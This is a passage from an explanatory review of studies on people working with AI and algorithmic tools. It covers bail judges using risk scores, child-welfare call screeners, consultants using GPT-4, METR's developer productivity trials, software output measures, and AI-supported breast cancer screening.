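Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so measuring treatment failure within 14 days may not detect a modest benefit. Judging written plans can instead overstate the benefit, because language models are good at producing text that looks thorough. In Nigeria, the reviewers who saw only the text were more impressed than the physicians who saw the patients.

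## Judges and child-welfare screeners using risk scores

In the diagnostic trials, researchers knew or could agree on the right answer to each case. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial is predicting what that person will do, and if the person stays in jail, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. This makes augmentation theory hard to test in courts, although they offer thousands of decisions with real consequences.

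A *pretrial risk score* estimates how likely a newly arrested person is to miss a court date or face a new arrest if released before trial. One widely studied example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age, current charge and criminal history. It produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula combines these with local policies and resources to recommend how to release the person. Such scores are simple formulas, closer to the ones in Meehl's 1954 review than to a chatbot, though researchers often describe them as AI.

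The judge sees the recommendation and can ignore it. Depending on the jurisdiction, the judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, set money bail, or order detention. The judge may also know things that the formula leaves out, such as the details of the charge or signs of mental illness.

### What court records leave out

Whether a release decision was right depends on what the person would do if released. Court records show this for only some defendants:

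| Judge's decision | Would cause trouble if released | Would cause no trouble if released |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Wrong decision, and the records show it | Right decision, and the records show it |
| **Detain** | Right decision, but nobody learns this | Wrong decision, but nobody learns this |

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the judge's own decisions select which cases have a known outcome.

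Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and jails the rest, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit an offence. Those 12 releases were mistakes. Jailing any of the other 20 was also a mistake if that person would have done neither, but no one can observe what they would have done, so the judge made between 12 and 32 mistakes.

The score is just as hard to assess. Suppose following it would also have meant releasing 80 people, 70 of whom the judge released and 10 of whom the judge detained. If 8 of the 70 caused trouble, the total under the score would be between 8 and 18, because nobody could observe how the other 10 would have behaved if released. That could be better or worse than the judge's 12.

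A judge may have a good reason to detain a defendant that the risk score doesn't include, such as a threat to a witness. If so, researchers would overrate the score by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

### Judges who override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. All the judges saw a locally developed risk score. They overrode 12 per cent of its release recommendations and 54 per cent of its detention recommendations.

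A judge may override a risk score simply because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) there would have been if the court had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who does better than the score must be better at choosing whom to release.

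This comparison still requires the outcomes of people whom the judge detained but who would have been released under the score. Cases reached judges more or less at random within each shift, so judges saw similar defendants on average. If one judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those defendants would approximate the rate if all judges released everyone below that score. Where no judge was so lenient, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the judges' release and misconduct rates. For example, if judges who released 80 per cent of a group saw 12 per cent misconduct, and those who released 90 per cent saw 13 per cent, a straight line gives 14 per cent for releasing everyone.

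They estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. As a group, the judges therefore performed worse than AI alone would have. The study can't show whether seeing the score helped them, because it has no comparison group of judges working without it.

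Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the main estimate that 90 per cent did worse than the score. The main result held up well when they changed the method. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the score. If they had not used the differences between judges, they could not have ruled out any share from 0 to 98 per cent.

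### What the better judges do differently

The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the score uses. In the terms of the 100-case example, they had much the same reliance level but better selection.

Experience, politics, gender, race and having a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. (Estimates for individual judges are noisy, so this group contains everyone who was not very likely to be worse than the score, including some judges who probably were.)

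The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's usual decisions from the score's inputs. Following either model would have led to almost the same misconduct rate. The better judges outperformed the model of their usual decisions, while the other judges did worse than the model of theirs. This suggests that the better judges used helpful information when they departed from their usual decisions.

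The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. These judges had usually played no part in releasing that defendant.

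Release conditions, as well as better prediction, may explain the better judges' results. These judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some judges may have achieved better results by helping the people they released, without being any better at choosing whom to release.

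The judges also had little chance to learn about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who spend longer with defendants might have more to add to a score, but they would also have more irrelevant details to react to.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how seeing a risk score affects a judge's decisions. In a randomly selected half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official making the decision received the PSA and its recommendation. In the other half, the official decided without them. The official chose between a *signature bond*, which lets the person go without paying, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

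Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Showing the recommendation made judges follow it somewhat more often:

| | Recommendation hidden (% of cases) | Recommendation shown (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with it | 69.9 | 75.5 |
| Judge is more lenient | 20.7 | 17.1 |
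| Judge is harsher | 9.4 | 7.4 |

Random assignment can also overcome the problem of selective labels. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, both groups should contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond and is recorded as causing no trouble, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. So if a larger share of one group gets signature bonds and causes no trouble, a smaller share of that group must have been given cash bail unnecessarily.

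For example, suppose each group has 100 people:

| | Signature bond, no trouble | Signature bond, trouble | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Recommendation shown | 62 | 14 | 24 |

Showing judges the recommendation prevented one wrong release and two unnecessary cash bails, because two more harmless people got signature bonds. The judges therefore made three fewer mistakes, though nobody knows how many they made in total.

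In the trial, the recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. According to the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the estimates were relatively precise, and the judge did not necessarily override the score in the right cases.

No defendant in the trial had a decision made by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. The range still showed that relying on the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. For new violent crime, the score's overall share of wrong decisions was also significantly higher. Decisions made by a large language model were worse than the judge's too. Since the judge was more accurate than the score, the lack of an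 augmentation gain means there was no synergy either.

### Why the two courts give different answers

The score did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge in Dane County, partly because the researchers measured different things.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' main measure treats unnecessary cash bail and a wrong release as equally bad, which favours lenient decisions. If 100 people each have a 25 per cent chance of a new arrest, giving them all signature bonds produces about 25 mistakes, and giving them all cash bail produces about 75. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in 25 per cent. By this measure, the PSA could therefore make more mistakes than the judge even if it ranked people by risk equally well. The method allows other weights, and treating unnecessary bail as less serious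 would improve the PSA's results relative to the judge's. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate constant.

The PSA may also have been a poor guide in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which found that people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The mid-Atlantic score predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

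The final report shows that the recommendations changed decisions but did not significantly change outcomes. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the official saw the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when the official did not. Among all defendants, 28 per cent of the PSA group and 27 per cent of the other group went on to new criminal activity, a difference that was not statistically significant. The PSA also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

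Griffin and colleagues suggest that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave on one kind of release but not on a stricter one, such as low cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have reduced misconduct very little. This also makes it harder to define a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct when the person would have caused trouble on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have stopped them. They acknowledge this limitation and say that considering the outcomes under both decisions would generally require stronger assumptions.

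### After a state introduces scores

Other researchers have compared outcomes across a whole state before and after judges started using scores. If misconduct among *all* defendants falls and the number in jail does not rise, decisions have probably improved. This comparison doesn't require knowing what each detained person would have done if released, but other changes at the same time can distort it.

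Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases increased only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose.

Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the study. From then on they also received recommendations, but only for cases below a certain score. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges have less to lose from a mistake when there is a recommendation, because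 they can partly blame the algorithm. If that is right, judges agreed more often partly because they could share the blame, and that part of the increase tells us little about whether they thought the score was accurate.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia. They found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

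### Call screeners who resisted faulty scores

The main evidence that workers can disregard bad scores comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A computer tool gives them a risk score based on the family's administrative records. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong.

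*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that child-welfare screeners saw, some of which were wrong because of a fault in the tool, with the scores the tool should have shown. The screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when the fault had made it wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. General algorithm aversion can't explain this, because it would make people reject correct scores just as readily.

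The screeners probably had two ways to notice that a score was wrong. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include, and they could consult the family's history. If a family with a long record of serious concerns got a very low score, anyone who read the file would have reason to doubt the score. The mid-Atlantic judges had less independent information, since the report that gave them the score was also their main source on the defendant.

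The type of error probably matters too. A fault in the inputs can produce a score that conflicts with facts on the screen, much as the AI's error in the maze experiment was visible because its path went through a wall. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a particular family, because most families with the same record turn out differently. In that case, the file may contain nothing odd. The Allegheny result shows that screeners could detect some malfunctions, but not that they could tell which correctly calculated scores would turn out to be wrong.

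Selective labels affect child welfare too, since the county may never learn what happened to a child if it doesn't investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the screeners' responses without knowing those outcomes because they used the corrected score as the standard. But the corrected score can also be wrong, so their result doesn't establish that screeners using the tool outperformed a properly working tool on its own.

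### Aims that the score does not measure

In all these comparisons, departing from an accurate score counts as a mistake unless it improves the outcomes the researchers measured. A judge might object that preventing missed court dates and new arrests is only part of the job.

This objection is strong for sentencing. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* notes that sentencing judges have several aims that are hard to measure, such as balancing retribution and mercy. Young people, for example, get higher risk scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia systematically treated them leniently. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

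Suppose a 19-year-old has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending and a 45-year-old who committed the same crime has a 20 per cent chance. A judge who gives the younger person the shorter sentence appears to have misjudged the risks, but may have predicted them correctly and decided that youth mattered more. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that such conflicts between goals may have led earlier researchers to overestimate how often judges make prediction errors.

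The objection is weaker for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with other aims would still be falling short of that duty. Angelova and colleagues also tested several aims judges might have had. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the score, almost the same share as before. Judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to produce smaller racial disparities in release, so the less accurate judges were not generally giving up accuracy for racial fairness. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the score in every group of defendants they examined, including groups by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

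These tests can't rule out every other aim. A judge may want to keep a parent with their children, and the data might not show who has children. But an unmeasured aim is a convincing defence of a judge's decisions only if it explains their pattern. It's hard to think of a legitimate aim that would make a judge detain more people for a few shifts because someone unconnected with their cases had committed a violent crime.

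Judges may also want to avoid blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout.

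## Consultants and programmers using generative AI

Consultants and programmers produce work such as market analyses and software features, rather than choosing between a few options as judges and call screeners do. Generative AI can now draft much of this work. Researchers measure how fast people work, how much they produce and how good it is. Most of these studies can show an augmentation gain but not synergy, because they don't measure how well the AI does alone.

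### Consultants on two kinds of task

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports one of the first large field experiments on generative AI, which tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026). The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what a language model can do. A model may handle one task well and fail at another that looks no harder to a person.

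Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. Some worked on tasks that GPT-4 handled well, and others on a task designed to mislead it.

The tasks that suited GPT-4 were 18 steps in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing marketing copy. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of these tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster. Graders rated the quality of their answers more than 40 per cent higher.

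Consultants who scored below average at baseline improved their scores by 43 per cent, and those who scored above average improved theirs by 17 per cent. Regression to the mean may exaggerate this difference, as in the study of radiologists by Yu and colleagues, because the same baseline scores were used to group the consultants and to measure their improvement.

In the misleading task, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss these details and produce fluent arguments for the wrong brand. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 alone and 60 per cent of those who also received the overview. Across both AI groups, the share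 of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI.

That loss implies that at least 19 in every 100 consultants would have been right alone but were wrong with GPT-4. The true number may be higher, since GPT-4 may also have helped a few people who would otherwise have been wrong. These consultants had the evidence they needed and most of their colleagues could interpret it, so lack of skill wasn't the problem. They probably read the interviews less closely because they already had a finished, well-argued answer. Lessons in prompting didn't prevent these mistakes, perhaps because such lessons teach people how to get an answer rather than how to check it. Graders rated the written arguments of consultants with GPT-4 more highly than those of consultants without it even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading only the memo could easily have missed the mistake.

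The experiment measured over-reliance with only one problem, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. It didn't measure how often consultants meet such problems at work, so its results can't establish whether the gains on tasks like the shoe project outweigh the losses.

### Experienced programmers who slowed down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to these projects for an average of five years.

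Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Defining the tasks beforehand matters because people using AI can otherwise look more productive just by splitting their work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

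Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each took. In the main estimate, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. This corrects for the tasks in the AI group being, by chance, slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted less than 44 per cent of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

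Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was often unreliable.
- It lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better, which fits the idea that experts have less to gain from help. But the trial was too small to establish any single cause.

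The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who knew which tasks it would speed up could have used it only for those and been no slower overall. The slowdown therefore suggests that developers often used AI on tasks where it slowed them down. Those who said they had used it more than usual because of the experiment slowed down about as much as the others. Other developers said that working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to accept slower work. But few could have knowingly accepted it, because the developers thought AI was making them faster.

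Before the tasks, the programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20 per cent. In other words, they believed that a job that takes 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 minutes with it, when it had actually taken about 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 per cent reduction and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

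The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they could not tell whether AI was helping. Their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual time when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. The effect of AI is hard to learn from experience because a programmer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

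### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can write and test code with little supervision. It had data from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) gave these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
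| Original trial, early 2025 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4 | −15 to +9 |

The new figures suggest that AI saves time, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR also considers them unreliable, mainly because a growning number of developers refuse to do half of their work without AI. Developers who expected the most from AI were therefore less likely to take part. Among those who did, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more developers unwilling to take part.

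Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three, so the average saving is 27.5 per cent. If the developer submits only the seven tasks with the small saving, the researchers will measure a saving of 5 per cent, even if they randomise those tasks carefully.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, which also hides some of AI's benefit. Other problems could distort the estimate in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI.

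METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. This conclusion assumes that developers are right about where AI helps. In the original trial, they thought it was saving time when it wasn't, so their reluctance to work without it doesn't prove that the benefit is large. They may just find work more pleasant with AI. One developer in the second experiment compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

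Some evidence suggests that the developers' expectations were informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, found a speedup of about 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers expected AI to shorten most. If the missing tasks resemble those, the true speedup is larger than the measured one. With deliberately generous assumptions to account for both missing tasks and missing developers, the estimated speedup is 20 per cent.

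METR is considering other designs, each with drawbacks. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would stop them from holding back tasks they might have to do without it, but even more developers might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also avoid this problem, but the work would be less realistic.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are much easier to run than experiments and produce much larger estimates of AI's benefits. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured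 effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group. An early look at some respondents' public work also suggested that the highest claims were exaggerated.

Records of AI use avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

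Time savings from AI can be overstated, partly because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that some code written with AI would have taken too long to be worth writing without it. Suppose a programmer spends two hours with AI on an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken 20 hours. If they would have made a plain chart in three hours without AI, then AI saved them one hour and gave them a somewhat better chart, which is a much smaller gain than the tenfold one implied by comparing two hours with 20.

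### A company that doubled its output

Company records can show whether people produce more over a longer period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging it into the product.

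The researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if an adopter went from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while those colleagues went from 10 to 12, the researchers would attribute only the rise from 12 to 15, or 25 per cent, to AI.

A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and rose further as they used it more. The company came close to its target after ten months. The gain at the observed level of use was about 50 per cent under strict controls for changes affecting everyone in the same month. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged people to experiment, and He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on what a typical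 company could expect.

The developers don't seem to have inflated their pull request counts much, although managers had made the count a target and such numbers are easy to inflate. The additional pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Much of the burden fell on code reviewers, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but with twice as many changes, there were still about twice as many to undo. The flat rate also doesn't show that reviewers are still catching what they used to, since code that works today may be hard to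 maintain later.

### From code to software that people use

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and measured their output at successive stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

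For developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, the increases were:

| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Counting lines of code would show a 17-fold increase, while counting finished versions would show an increase of 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to *weak links*, stages where people still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it.

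They measure how well AI's output can replace this human effort with an *elasticity of substitution*, which they estimate at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that the two are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into finishing it, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

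(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. By the same formula, doubling both code and human effort would double output, so a company that has already sped up coding gains little from speeding it up further unless it also speeds up review and release.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for effects on users in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply in some. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and MIT Sloan reports no matching increase in downloads or user reviews. A growing share of new apps never reached a modest audience. These apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and it isn't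 possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. Some of the benefit may also be in software that companies write for their own use, which the marketplaces don't include.

This study was not randomised either, and people may install a coding tool just as they begin a busy period. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same analysis on tools without AI. Such a bias would also more easily explain why the gains exist than why they shrink at each stage.

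### What the AI could have done alone

Two of these results rule out synergy even though nobody measured the AI alone. Consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on the misleading task, and METR's first group of developers took longer with AI than without it.

The positive results leave the question open. Consultants with GPT-4 wrote better answers about shoes than consultants without it, but GPT-4's own drafts might have scored just as well, or better. (A later section gives the pooled results for tasks in which people create something.)

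In programming, whether people and AI do better together depends on what counts as finished. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own for some of the projects in the trial. But the agents usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a person still had to complete the work. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. To find out what its developers still added, researchers would have to compare the AI's first version of the code with the version people approved.

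## Dividing the work between people and AI

In most of the experiments so far, the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides every case. An alternative is to divide the work, either by having the AI decide some cases and a person the rest, or by having each do part of every case. For example, the AI could find the evidence and the person could weigh it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes *deferral*, in which either the person or the AI makes the final judgment on a case, from *judgment integration*, which combines both judgments.

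At one extreme, the AI handles every case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI system screened for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it.

Splitting cases between a person and an AI system can produce more correct decisions than the AI would alone, but only if the person does better than the AI on the cases they receive, whatever their average accuracy. Suppose the AI would get 80 of 100 cases right on its own, including 10 of the 20 with its lowest confidence scores. If those 20 go to a person who gets 14 right, the total rises to 84. If the person also finds them hard and gets only 8 right, the total falls to 78.

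### Deciding which mammograms need a second reader

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used AI to decide which mammograms would get a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial combined dividing the work with the usual AI advice.

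The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines these results with the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial:

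| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (per 1,000 women) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers (per 1,000 women) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening detected (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, 100 mammograms took about 112 readings instead of 200, so about 12 got a second reader. Gommers suggests in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that the time saved might shorten patients' waiting times.

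Using a second reader only for the highest scores makes sense if most cancers get those scores. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), which also used a scale from 1 to 10, reported that 92.7 per cent of the cancers detected at screening and 40 per cent of the interval cancers had scored 10.

AusDoc's headline overstates the effect on interval cancers. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20 per cent higher with AI. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), but Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

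The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret because of how sensitivity is calculated. Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening detects more cancers, even if just as many appear later. AI-supported reading detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. Earlier detection may save lives, but detecting cancers that would never have caused symptoms leads to unnecessary treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor such overdiagnosis.

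### What the AI might have done alone

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. The trial therefore shows an augmentation gain for the screening programme but can't show synergy. It also can't show how much of the gain came from sorting the mammograms and how much from helping radiologists find suspicious areas. The single radiologist who read each lower-risk mammogram may have caught cancers that the AI would have missed, or may have added little.

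Running AI on old mammograms gives some idea of how it performs alone. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' specificity, the AI flagged 1,273 cancers and the radiologists 1,291. The AI found fewer of the cancers that screening had detected (1,156 against 1,252) but more of the interval cancers (117 against 39). This difference is partly a matter of definition, since a cancer counts as detected at screening because radiologists found it. The Norwegian study also found AI alone about as sensitive as the first radiologist (68.3 against 68.6 per cent).

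If AI alone is about as good as one radiologist, the Swedish arrangement probably performs better than AI alone. But these studies used different populations and a single radiologist as the standard, so they can't replace an AI-alone comparison in the trial.

Another arrangement keeps the human and AI judgments separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. It also prevents the AI from influencing the first two readings, whereas radiologists who saw AI predictions on every case were influenced by them. However, it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

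### Letting the person or the AI delegate

In the Swedish trial, the AI's score determined how much human attention a case received. People could instead decide which cases to give to the AI. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter, 2022) compared the two approaches on an image-classification task at which the AI was more accurate than people. The combination did better than either alone when the AI chose which images to pass to people, even if the people weren't very good at the task. People who chose which images to pass to the AI delegated badly and did not benefit.

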